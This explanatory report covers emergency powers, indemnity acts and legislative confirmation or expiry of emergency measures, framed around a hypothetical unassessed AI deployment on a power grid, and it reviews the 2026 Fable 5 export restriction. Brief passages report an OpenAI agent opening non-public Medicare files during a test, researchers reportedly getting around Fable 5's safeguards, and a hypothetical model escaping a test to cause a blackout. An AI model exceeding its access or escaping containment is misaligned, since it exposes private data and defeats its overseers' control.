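| Jamaica, 1865 | Governor, soldiers and others acting in good faith | Victims | The claim, with no compensation from Eyre |
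| Indemnity Act, 1920 | British officials acting in good faith | The state, for property and business losses | Most lawsuits |
| Telephone companies, 2008 | Companies that helped the NSA | Customers | Claims against the companies |
| PREP Act, 2005 | Makers and users of emergency medical products | A public fund, in some cases | Most lawsuits, before any injury |

### Why a legislature may forgive but not punish

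A legislature can forgive a minister who broke the law in an emergency, but in most democracies it can't make the minister's conduct a crime after the fact. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), Justice Samuel Chase explained that the US Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws covers those that make a past innocent act criminal, make a past crime more serious, increase its punishment or change the rules of evidence to make conviction easier. He accepted that laws of pardon could be retroactive. The European Convention on Human Rights also forbids governments to punish conduct that was not a crime at the time.

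The US Constitution also bans bills of attainder, which are laws that punish an identifiable person without a trial. English lawyers once accepted that Parliament could pass them. Dicey quotes the judge Edward Coke, who listed convicting a dead man of treason among Parliament's powers.

The American ban on bills of attainder may protect companies too. After an accident shut down a nuclear plant in 2000, New York's legislature forbade the utility Consolidated Edison to pass the costs on to its customers. A federal appeals court struck the law down as a bill of attainder in 2002. But in 2018 another appeals court upheld a ban on Kaspersky software in federal computer systems, because Congress was protecting the systems, not punishing the company. After the grid attack, Congress could probably stop agencies from buying the developer's model for security reasons, but it could not fine the developer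 by name.

There are good reasons to treat retroactive punishment and retroactive forgiveness differently. Nobody can obey a law that doesn't exist yet, and legislators who could criminalize past conduct might use that power against their opponents. Forgiveness doesn't wrong the person forgiven in either way, but it may wrong the victim, as it did when Phillips lost a claim he already had.

American law protects such claims only weakly. Congress can often end a pending lawsuit, but the Supreme Court held in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) that it can't reopen a final judgment. A patient injured on day 0 has almost no chance of getting a final judgment by day 30.

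Courts sometimes allow new civil liability for past conduct. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress make coal companies pay benefits to former miners with lung disease because this was a reasonable way to spread the cost of the miners' work. The Court was more doubtful about using such liability to deter or to blame. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five justices held that a company that had left the coal business in 1965 could not be made to pay for retired miners' health care, though they disagreed about the reason. The Court also requires clear wording in a statute before it applies new liability to past conduct.

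Congress might therefore be able to make grid-model developers contribute to the care of injured patients, provided the charge is proportionate to their part in the harm. A very large charge meant to punish one developer would probably fail. A legislature that wants a severe penalty has to enact it before the emergency, because afterwards it can usually only reduce penalties.

### How forgiveness changes the next decision

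Officials who break the law in an emergency may expect indemnity. Dicey wrote that when Parliament suspended habeas corpus, officials expected an indemnity act to follow, and Parliament passed one. But he also called the relief "prospective and uncertain", since public anger over abuses could make it hard to obtain. A writer quoted in *The Northern Ireland Act 1972* (1972) thought the hope of indemnity encourages "acts of vigour" but also "violations of law and of humanity".

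A law can lose its force when legislators routinely forgive people who break it. Almost every year from 1727 to 1828, Parliament indemnified Protestant Dissenters who had taken municipal office without receiving the Anglican sacrament. The penalties remained on the statute book, but Dissenters had little reason to fear them. This was good for religious freedom, but a safety assessment requirement would become just as ineffective if legislators excused violations every year.

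An invented example shows when indemnity weakens deterrence. Suppose that the penalty for deploying an unassessed model is $100 million and that the authorities detect 80% of deployments. Some deployments are justified by the emergency and others are not. For each kind:

expected penalty = chance of detection × penalty × (1 − chance of indemnity)

If the legislature indemnifies 90% of justified deployments, the expected penalty for a justified deployment is 0.8 × $100 million × 0.1, or $8 million. If it indemnifies only 20% of unjustified deployments, the expected penalty for an unjustified one is 0.8 × $100 million × 0.8, or $64 million.

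| Legislature's policy | Justified deployment | Unjustified deployment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never indemnifies | $80 million | $80 million | $0 |
| Indemnifies 90% of justified and 20% of unjustified cases | $8 million | $64 million | $56 million |
| Indemnifies 70% of both | $24 million | $24 million | $0 |

Suppose that the developer would gain $30 million from any deployment, in fees and reputation. If the legislature never forgives, the developer does not deploy its model even when the country needs it. If the legislature forgives 70% of both justified and unjustified deployments, the developer goes ahead with both. Only the selective policy makes the justified deployment worthwhile and the unjustified one too expensive. A larger penalty would not fix the 70% policy, because it would raise the expected penalty equally for both kinds of deployment.

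If disclosure makes detection certain, the selective policy still gives developers a reason to hide a justified deployment, because disclosing it raises the expected penalty from $8 million to $10 million. The legislature can fix this by refusing indemnity to anyone who hid the deployment. The expected penalty for hiding it would then be $80 million, compared with $10 million for disclosing it.

South Africa's amnesty committee applied a similar condition after apartheid. It could grant amnesty for politically motivated crimes only to people who fully disclosed them. It received about 7,000 applications and granted amnesty to fewer than 1,200 people. Those crimes were far worse than a skipped assessment, but the example shows that conditional amnesty can carry a real risk of refusal.

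The calculation assumes that the developer knows which kind of deployment it is making and that legislators can usually tell the two kinds apart. To do that, legislators would at least need to see what the developer knew at hour six, including failed tests and safer tools it could have offered. Without that evidence, they may forgive both kinds at about the same rate, even if they mean to be selective.

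Refusing to decide on indemnity may also prolong the emergency. According to *Responsible government in the Dominions (Vol. 1)*, the government in Natal kept martial law in force until its indemnity act had received royal assent, apparently because civil courts could examine its conduct once martial law ended. A minister who fears lawsuits may have a similar reason to say that the attack on the grid isn't over.

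### Who pays in the grid example

Suppose the model cut off a hospital's power on day 0 and the patients suffered $40 million in harm. The fine for skipping the assessment and the compensation for the patients serve different purposes, so the legislature should decide them separately.

The legislature could waive the fine and leave the patients free to sue the developer. They would have to prove their case against a company with good lawyers and most of the technical records. If they won, the developer would pay $40 million for a deployment that earned it $30 million. It would lose money even if the deployment was justified, and the next developer might refuse to help.

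Protection like that given to the telephone companies would solve the developer's problem by leaving the patients without compensation, which is hard to defend. The whole country benefits if a model saves the grid, so a few injured patients should not bear the losses.

A better arrangement would pay the patients from public money first, without making them prove fault. If the deployment was justified and the developer disclosed it, the state would bear the cost, as Congress did for Captain Little. If the deployment was unjustified, or the developer hid a known fault, the state would recover the money from the developer and also impose the fine. In either case, the law would protect control-room staff who followed instructions in good faith. The fund would need money from the start and independent review of its decisions, neither of which the PREP Act guarantees.

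The developer may want a promise of indemnity before it switches the model on. A minister can't promise that the legislature will pass an indemnity act, but may be able to sign an indemnity contract under existing law. A 1958 US statute, for example, lets some agencies agree to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. Such a contract should exclude wilful misconduct and the concealment of test results. Otherwise the developer could obtain protection in the first hours of the emergency that the legislature might refuse a month later.

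In variant B, legislators on day 30 can't know whom the copied model will harm. If they block every claim "arising from the deployment", they could take away the rights of people not yet injured. They should limit the indemnity to what happened in the control rooms and leave claims over the copied model open, even though the harm could grow beyond what the developer can pay for.

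## Confirmation votes and expiry dates

Ratification and indemnity deal with past actions. If an emergency measure is still in force when legislators meet, they also face a decision about whether it should continue. They often avoid that decision because they are divided, busy or afraid of being blamed for getting it wrong. The most important provision in an emergency law is therefore the one that determines what happens if the legislature does nothing.

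Under lapse by default, a measure ends unless the legislature confirms it, while under the opposite rule it continues until the legislature stops it. The choice matters a great deal, as the record of the United States shows. It has used the second rule for presidential emergencies since 1976.

### The US National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s a Senate committee began studying what would happen if the United States ended its only known national emergency, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found three more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress then wrote a general law on how emergencies begin and end.

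Under the U.S. *National Emergencies Act* (1976), only the president can declare a national emergency. The president must send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it. A declaration gives the president access only to special powers in other statutes, and he must name the ones he intends to use. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, has counted more than 130 provisions that grant such powers.

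The president can end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can end one by enacting a joint resolution, which has the force of a statute. The act fast-tracks such a resolution. A committee has 15 calendar days to report it, the full house then has three days to vote, and the other house follows the same timetable. If both houses used all their time and agreed on the text, the process would take 36 days.

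The act also requires each house to "meet to consider a vote" on every emergency at least once every six months. Congress has treated this review as an opportunity to vote rather than a duty, although Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves" to face the problem regularly. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee reviewed one emergency twice in 1980, but found no public record of another such review until 2005.

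Under the act's one lapse rule, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of renewal in the preceding 90 days. Publishing a notice takes little effort, so presidents renew emergencies for decades. On November 5, 2026, 51 national emergencies were in force, and the oldest, concerning Iran, had lasted 47 years, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

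### Chadha and the arithmetic of a veto

The act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needed a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. Many statutes of the time contained a similar "legislative veto", which let Congress delegate a power and still cancel particular uses of it.

The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives then cancelled the suspension by its own resolution, as a statute allowed. The Court held that a decision that changes people's legal rights is a legislative act, so both houses must pass it and present it to the president, who may veto it. A concurrent resolution to end an emergency doesn't meet this requirement because it passes both houses but never goes to the president.

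Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution in 1985. Under the original rule, a president's disagreement would not have caused an impasse, because two simple majorities were enough to end the emergency. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, nevertheless argued that it made little practical difference because the impasse would be the same either way.

To end an emergency the president wants to continue, Congress now has to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house. With full attendance, that means 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of either 34 senators or 146 representatives.

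In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to help pay for a wall. Congress passed two resolutions to end the emergency, and he vetoed both.

| Resolution | House vote to end it | Senate vote to end it | Override attempt | Votes short of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | House, 248–181 | 38 |
| September–October 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Senate, 53–36 | 7 |

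The emergency continued even though majorities in both houses voted twice in one year to end it. Slowness wasn't the problem, since Congress passed the first resolution 20 days after it was introduced.

A majority that supports the president can also prevent a vote. Each house may change its own procedures, even those written into a statute, and the House of Representatives has repeatedly switched off the fast track. In June 2021 it did so for a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency. The sponsor introduced an identical resolution two days later, so the House switched off the fast track for every resolution on that emergency. In March 2025 it kept the 15-day committee deadline from arriving for resolutions on an emergency used to impose new tariffs, by adopting a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for them.

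By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, after passing the House 229 to 197 and the Senate 68 to 23. President Biden disliked the resolution but signed it. By then the emergency was three years old, and his administration had already planned to end it in May. This one success therefore isn't good evidence that Congress can end an emergency that a president wants to continue.

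An opening statement in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 118-343* described an "imbalance of power" in which presidents can easily declare emergencies but Congress finds it very hard to end them.

### Senator Sanders declares an AI emergency

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency" and demanded "immediate and bold action from Congress" (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*). His declaration has no effect under the National Emergencies Act, which lets only the president declare an emergency. No vote followed (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had been in a Senate committee since September.

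A single senator can't declare a national emergency, and ending one over a veto takes 67 votes in a full Senate. Congress can also regulate AI without an emergency declaration, by passing a statute like Sanders's bill. He plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, after Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections. Overriding a veto of that bill would take the same majority.

A presidential declaration would not have paused AI development by itself either. The president would have had to find a suitable power in an existing statute.

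Sanders had earlier supported bills under which a presidential emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved an extension, according to The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now*. Someone can consistently believe that AI is an emergency and want Congress to decide how long a president may use emergency powers.

### Lapse by default in Britain, India and Italy

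Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations that suspend or modify almost any statute. A minister could probably use it to set aside an assessment requirement for the grid model. The government must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Parliament can also amend them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though the government can then make new ones. Anything officials did under the regulations before they lapsed remains valid.

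The government has never used these powers. During the COVID-19 pandemic it relied on public health law, which has looser time limits, and on a new statute. A strict expiry rule has little effect if ministers can reach the same result under another law.

Article 352 of India's constitution allows a proclamation of emergency for war, external aggression or armed rebellion. The proclamation lapses after one month unless both houses of parliament approve it. Each approval lasts six months and requires a majority of each house's total membership and two-thirds of those voting. A simple majority of the lower house can end the emergency earlier, and a tenth of its members can force a special sitting to consider ending it.

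India adopted most of these protections in 1978, after a bad experience with a weaker rule. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government had proclaimed an emergency in June 1975, when approval needed only simple majorities within two months. Both houses approved it in July, while many opposition members were in jail, and it lasted until March 1977. Legislators have a veto if an emergency lapses without their approval, but they must be free to use it. The two-thirds requirement helps somewhat, because a government would have to jail or win over more legislators.

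Italy has the most severe rule. Under Article 77 of its constitution, the government can issue a decree with the force of law in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency. It must present the decree to parliament the same day. If parliament doesn't convert the decree into a statute within 60 days, the decree loses effect from the day it was issued. Parliament can then pass a law to settle the position of people who relied on it.

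Italian governments long avoided this rule by reissuing decrees that were about to expire. The Constitutional Court banned the practice in 1996, except where the new decree had substantially different content or new grounds for urgency. Any expiry date needs a similar ban, or the executive can renew the measure indefinitely.

### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korea's constitution puts the burden of ending martial law on the legislature, but does not require the president's consent. A president who declares martial law must notify the National Assembly without delay, and must lift it if a majority of all members (151 of 300) demands this.

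At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, of anti-state activity. A military decree soon banned all political activity, including the Assembly's work, and put the media under military control.

Members hurried to the Assembly building. Police blocked the gates, and several members climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. Soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke in through windows, while staff piled up furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers to slow them down. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out before enough had gathered to vote.

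At about 1 a.m., the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, with some members of Yoon's own party voting in favor. The soldiers began to withdraw, but Yoon didn't announce that he would comply until about 4:30 a.m., six hours after his declaration. The Assembly impeached him on December 14 by 204 votes to 85. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

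This is the best modern example of a legislature ending an emergency measure by vote, but it was a narrow success. If the police and soldiers had kept out 40 of the 190 members, the Assembly could not have passed the demand, and martial law would have continued. The Constitutional Court gave much of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If martial law had lapsed by default without a vote, keeping members out would have worked against Yoon. But even the seven days allowed by the British act would have been far too long here, so a country needs an early vote to end a measure as well as an expiry date.

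The Assembly also had advantages that it would lack after a secret AI deployment. Yoon had announced martial law on television, every member understood what it meant, and soldiers could reverse it by withdrawing.

### Canada's emergency of 2022

Canada's rule lies between the American and British ones. Either House of Parliament can end an emergency by refusing to confirm it. If neither House votes, a public order emergency, the type the government declared in 2022, still expires after 30 days.

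In late January 2022, truck drivers and other opponents of COVID-19 rules blocked the streets around Parliament in Ottawa. Others closed border crossings, including the bridge between Windsor and Detroit, which police cleared under ordinary law on February 13. The next day Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency, the first use of the Emergencies Act since Parliament passed it in 1988. New regulations banned certain assemblies, let the government require towing companies to remove trucks, and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. Police cleared central Ottawa over the following weekend.

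The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on February 21 by 185 votes to 151, with the New Democratic Party supporting the Liberal government. By then police had cleared the main blockades, and critics asked why the government still needed the powers. The Senate began its debate the next day. The government revoked the declaration on February 23, before the senators had voted, which ended the debate.

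Justice Paul Rouleau led the inquiry that the act requires after every emergency, and reported in February 2023. He reluctantly concluded that the government had met the legal threshold, and said reasonable people could disagree.

The Federal Court did disagree in January 2024. Justice Richard Mosley held that the declaration was unreasonable because the government had not shown a national emergency that existing laws could not handle. He also found that parts of the regulations violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. He acknowledged that he had hindsight and a fuller record than ministers had in February 2022, and that he might have agreed with them at the time. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in January 2026, and the government asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case.

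The House of Commons approved the emergency, the inquiry narrowly accepted it, and two courts found it unlawful. The courts could still review the declaration because the Commons had voted only on whether it could continue, not to ratify it. The table compares the two countries with the other systems.

| System | If the legislature is silent | How the legislature can end the measure | What happens to earlier acts |
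|---|---|---|---|
| United States, National Emergencies Act | Continues, if the president renews it yearly | Joint resolution, with two-thirds of each house after a veto | Unaffected |
| South Korea, martial law | Continues | Majority of all Assembly members | Unaffected |
| Canada, public order emergency | Expires after 30 days | Defeat in either House | Unaffected |
| Britain, Civil Contingencies Act | Lapses seven days after the government presents the regulations | Both Houses must vote to end them earlier | Unaffected |
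| India, Article 352 | Lapses after one month | Simple majority of the lower house | Unaffected |
| Italy, decree-laws | Lapses after 60 days | Refusal to convert | Lose their legal basis from the start |

### What parliaments did during COVID-19

The pandemic put most of the world's emergency laws to use at once, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare them. *The Bound Executive* (2021), by the law professors Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, surveyed the responses of 106 countries and found that legislatures, courts and regional governments often constrained national executives. This is evidence against the view that an emergency inevitably leaves the executive in charge. The survey does not show that each intervention improved a decision.

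*Should I Stay (Open) or Should I Close?* (Waismel-Manor et al., 2022) examines whether legislatures in 159 countries kept working during the first wave of the pandemic. Legislatures in weaker democracies were more likely to restrict their work, and the severity of the outbreak did not explain which ones did. The data can't prove that governments used the virus as an excuse, but they suggest that public health wasn't the only reason for closing a parliament.

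In a third comparison, Edgell and colleagues checked 144 countries for seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, including emergency measures with no time limit and improper restrictions on the legislature. Their paper, *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), reports no sign that governments with more violations had fewer deaths. This is a correlation, since richer countries and those with better health systems may differ in many other ways, but it still counts against the claim that governments had to sideline legislatures to protect people.

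These studies compare whole countries, so they don't isolate the effect of an expiry date. England's first lockdown shows how one worked. The health secretary made the regulations on March 26, 2020, under a law that gave Parliament 28 days to approve them. Long recesses didn't count toward the 28 days, and Parliament was in recess until April 21. The House of Commons approved the regulations on May 4, after 39 days, by which time the government had amended them. Members could hardly vote to reopen the country overnight, so the vote gave them little influence over rules that had kept most people at home for over five weeks.

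### The backlash in American states

All fifty US governors used emergency powers during the pandemic, and many legislatures thought the governors had used them for too long. In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer issued nearly 200 executive orders over several months. A 1976 emergency statute required the legislature's approval to continue an emergency past 28 days. When the legislature refused to extend the emergency in April 2020, Whitmer relied on a 1945 statute with no such limit.

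The Michigan Supreme Court struck down the 1945 law on October 2, 2020. Days later, the state health department issued new orders on masks and gatherings under a different statute, according to the Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026). The center's legal foundation helped bring the lawsuit, so it is not a neutral source. The center counts 30 Michigan laws that give officials emergency powers, and reports that in 2022 Whitmer vetoed eight bills to limit them. Her conduct again shows that a time limit on one power can push the executive towards another.

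Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution in 2021 so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The Cato Institute supports such limits but regrets that states wrote them after the powers had been used, when the debate had become "unnecessarily partisan".

In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (2026), the law professor Gregory Schwab counts sixteen states, with about 43 percent of the US population, that moved emergency power from governors to legislatures. In some of them, declarations now expire after as little as ten days. Schwab argues that these reforms went badly wrong. He distinguishes "structural disablements", which stop a governor from responding, from "principled constraints", which make a governor answer for the response.

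His opening example is a tornado in Kentucky that destroys homes and breaches a dam. The governor's orders expire after 30 days unless the legislature extends them, but Kentucky's legislature is part-time and may not be in session. If the declaration lapses, federal aid may stall too, because in practice states need an active declaration to get it. The relief effort in this example stops because the legislature failed to meet, even though nobody opposes it.

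He also argues that letting a legislature end an emergency by doing nothing may defeat what most voters want, because the whole state elects the governor, while gerrymandered districts can give a party control of the legislature with a minority of the votes. He thinks that letting a legislature cancel a governor's orders without passing a law raises the same constitutional problem that the Supreme Court found in *Chadha*, though each state's constitution has its own rules on this.

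Schwab proposes that the legislature meet automatically when a governor declares an emergency. He would also require better reports, let legislators change particular orders without ending the whole emergency, and give voters a direct say in some cases. Automatic sessions are an especially good idea because they remove the main danger of lapse by default while keeping its benefits.

His broader case is less convincing. He was general counsel of Pennsylvania, one of the states whose reforms he criticises, and he leaves it to future research to test whether the reforms have made emergency responses worse. Kentucky is also a counterexample, whatever one thinks of its legislature's decisions. In September 2021, after the courts had upheld its new limits, the legislature met in a special session called by the governor. It kept some measures and ended others, extending the COVID-19 emergency until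 January but cancelling the statewide mask requirement for schools.

### Proposals for Congress

In November 2026 the law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver proposed replacing the American rule. They argue in the abstract of their chapter, in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), that many federal emergency powers have become "near-blank checks". They want both new legislation and courts that don't defer to the president.

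Somin (2026) presented the proposals to a wider audience in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*. EconoTimes reported that a presidential declaration would last 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, and would then need new legislation to continue. Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would last 30 or 60 days without an extension. Courts could also decide for themselves whether there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat", as this statute requires.

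The Brennan Center prefers a 30-day limit, and a bipartisan 2023 Senate bill used the same figure. Under that bill, an emergency would have ended on the thirtieth day unless the U.S. Congress enacted a joint resolution of approval. The bill went to committee.

Any of these rules would require the president to win more votes to continue an emergency. At present he can keep one in force with the support of 34 senators. If emergencies lapsed by default, he would need a majority in both houses. *Chadha* would not be an obstacle, because the president would sign a resolution continuing his own emergency. Ackerman's rising majorities would make each later renewal harder.

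Letting emergencies lapse by default also gives a minority the power to block renewal. Senate rules usually let 41 senators prevent a final vote, so 41 senators could end a necessary state of emergency unless the law limited debate on renewals. Congress would have to protect this fast-track procedure better than it has under the present act, because a majority in either house could still set it aside.

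A shorter limit isn't always better. In 10 days legislators can learn that an attack has happened, but they may not learn what an AI model did in the control rooms. They might then renew the emergency because they are afraid to let it lapse, and the government would claim their support. A 30-day limit gives them more time but lets a harmful measure run three times as long. For a measure that officials can easily switch off and on again, the shorter limit seems preferable, because the legislature can correct a mistaken lapse more easily than a mistaken continuation.

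### Can the legislature meet at all?

Expiry dates depend on legislators being able to assemble and vote, which a long blackout could prevent by closing airports, cutting phone networks and leaving the capitol without power. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) is about what state legislatures could do after AI disrupts critical infrastructure. Frazier points out that scholars have studied governors' emergency powers far more than those of legislatures.

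Thirty-five state constitutions contain a continuity-of-government provision based on a template that the federal government circulated during the Cold War. These provisions generally let a legislature replace officials who can't serve and set aside some normal procedures, such as rules on where it meets or how many members must be present. Legislatures have rarely invoked them, so courts haven't settled which events trigger them or how much power they give.

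Many of the provisions refer to disasters caused by enemy attack, because their drafters had nuclear war in mind. If foreign hackers used AI to shut down the grid, a court might accept that as an enemy attack. That would be harder to argue if a company's model escaped from a test and caused a blackout nobody intended. Frazier wants states to settle such questions before they need the provisions, ideally by amending them.

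The uncertainty matters most when measures lapse by default. If the legislature can't meet, the measure ends when the country may need it most. A law could pause the deadline until legislators can assemble, but the executive would benefit from preventing them from meeting, as Yoon tried to do. Remote voting would work better in many emergencies, though not if an attack had taken down the networks.

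### What is left to confirm in the grid example

If the grid minister acted under a lawful emergency declaration and switched the model off when the attack ended on day 3, legislators in most of these systems would have almost nothing to decide when they vote on day 30.

In Britain, the regulations would have lapsed by the second week unless Parliament had approved them. Under the 14-day rule proposed for AI emergencies, the declaration would have ended on day 14. A Canadian government could revoke its declaration on day 3 and avoid a vote altogether, as it avoided the Senate's vote in 2022, but it would still face an inquiry. In the United States, the emergency could still be in force, and Congress could try to end it. But under the act, ending an emergency doesn't affect actions already taken, pending cases, or penalties already incurred, so the minister's orders would remain valid and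 an injured patient's lawsuit would continue.

The 1958 statute that lets agencies indemnify contractors is one of a few laws wholly exempt from the National Emergencies Act. If the government had signed a contract under it to protect the developer, ending the emergency would leave that contract in place.

A vote on day 30 could still matter if the emergency powers outlasted the attack. The minister might be allowed to switch the model back on without an assessment, and the company might still have remote access to the control rooms. Legislators should ask about such permissions specifically. A motion to continue "the emergency" could pass because members fear another attack, even if most don't know it would also keep an unassessed model available.

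Only the Italian rule lets parliament make a real decision about the original deployment. If the government had set aside a national assessment requirement by decree, and parliament refused to convert the decree, the deployment would lose its legal basis from the start. The minister and the company would then have acted without authority, and parliament could decide whom to protect. This possibility gives a minister a reason for caution at hour six that an ordinary expiry date doesn't. The drawback is that control-room staff and suppliers who obeyed the decree while it was in force could learn weeks later that it had never been valid, so parliament would need to protect them in the same vote.

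## Two cases from 2026: the suspended Claude models and the Medicare breach

In 2026, legislators in the United States and Australia each had an AI event to review after the fact. On June 12, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic took them offline. Six days later, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The US government had most of the information about the restriction, while OpenAI had most of the information about the breach.

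The two cases are mainly useful as tests of whether a legislature can find out what happened and judge it, because neither was an emergency deployment. The Commerce Department ordered an emergency withdrawal and reversed the order in less than three weeks. The Australian breach was an accident during a test, so nobody had made a decision that Parliament could ratify or end.

### The order of June 12

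Anthropic's Mythos model is good at finding security holes in software, so the company announced in April 2026 that only a small group of partners could use it. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards against hacking, as Duncan (2026) explains in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*. Anthropic released it to the public on June 9. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Amazon then warned the government that its researchers might have found a way around the safeguards.

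At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models that evening for everyone, including American customers.

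### The disputed legal authority

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter. US export rules require a licence for certain goods and technologies, and the Commerce Department can write to a single company to inform it that something else needs one too. The department has often sent such letters to American chip companies about customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It keeps the letters private, and broader public restrictions often follow.

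Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national worldwide, not just particular customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department was controlling access to a model as well as the model itself, which was also new. A customer who queries Fable 5 receives an answer, but the model stays on a server.

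It was unclear which power the department had used. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick understood that he had combined two. The first is a regulation that lets the department require a licence if it finds an unacceptable risk that an export will serve a foreign military intelligence agency. The second is the part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies.

Each power has a drawback for the government. The regulation allows a quick private letter, but the department would have to explain why a rule about military intelligence covers ordinary customers and Anthropic's own engineers. The emerging technology provisions seem to fit a new AI model better. But the members read them as requiring the department to consult other agencies and give public notice first, and nobody had suggested that it gave notice.

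The government could reasonably reply that a spy can open an ordinary customer account, so a narrower order would have been easy to evade. That argument supports a broad restriction, but it doesn't explain why the department could skip the notice, unless the department relied on the regulation alone.

Because the Export Control Reform Act is a permanent statute, Lutnick didn't have to declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. His order had no expiry date and didn't need confirmation from Congress.

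### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick gave no specific reason in his letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort". If that is accurate, officials tried persuasion first, though a few hours is a short time to examine a disputed technical finding. Officials had also considered export controls on Mythos a few weeks earlier, when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to it, but held off after Anthropic cancelled the access.

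In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company made three main objections:

- **The finding was minor.** Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few simple vulnerabilities that people already knew about. Other public models could find them too.
- **The standard was impossible to meet.** No developer can currently make a model's safeguards perfect. If one narrow weakness justified a recall, Anthropic argued, developers could hardly release new models at all.
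- **The process was unfair.** Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the first objection in an open letter. The objection isn't conclusive, because a way around the safeguards that exposes minor bugs in a demonstration might expose serious ones if other people used it. Anthropic also had a large commercial interest in the outcome. But the government published no evidence of a more serious danger, so outsiders couldn't weigh its case against the company's.

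The argument about process is stronger because it doesn't depend on how dangerous Fable 5 was. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and some observers suspected that the administration was singling the company out. If the government acted for purely technical reasons, it could easily have answered that suspicion by showing Congress its evidence.

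### Twelve questions from the House

On June 18 two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (US House of Representatives, 2026), contains twelve questions. The main ones were:

- Which legal powers did the department use, and did it follow the process they require?
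- What facts showed a risk of military intelligence use, and who carried out the technical evaluations?
- Did other models have the same capability, and had the department tested them by the same standard?
- When did officials first raise their concerns with Anthropic, and did they give it a chance to fix the problem?
- What would it take to lift the restriction, and who would decide?
- Would other developers receive similar letters?

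These are good questions for a legislature to ask about any emergency measure, because they separate its legal basis, the evidence for it and how to end it. The members asked for a reply by June 26 and said they would welcome a briefing, classified if necessary. But four members writing on their own can't compel an answer, whereas a House committee can issue a subpoena. The department doesn't seem to have published a reply, though it may have briefed the members privately.

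By June 27 the department had eased the order to let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 Lutnick announced that he was withdrawing the controls on both models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

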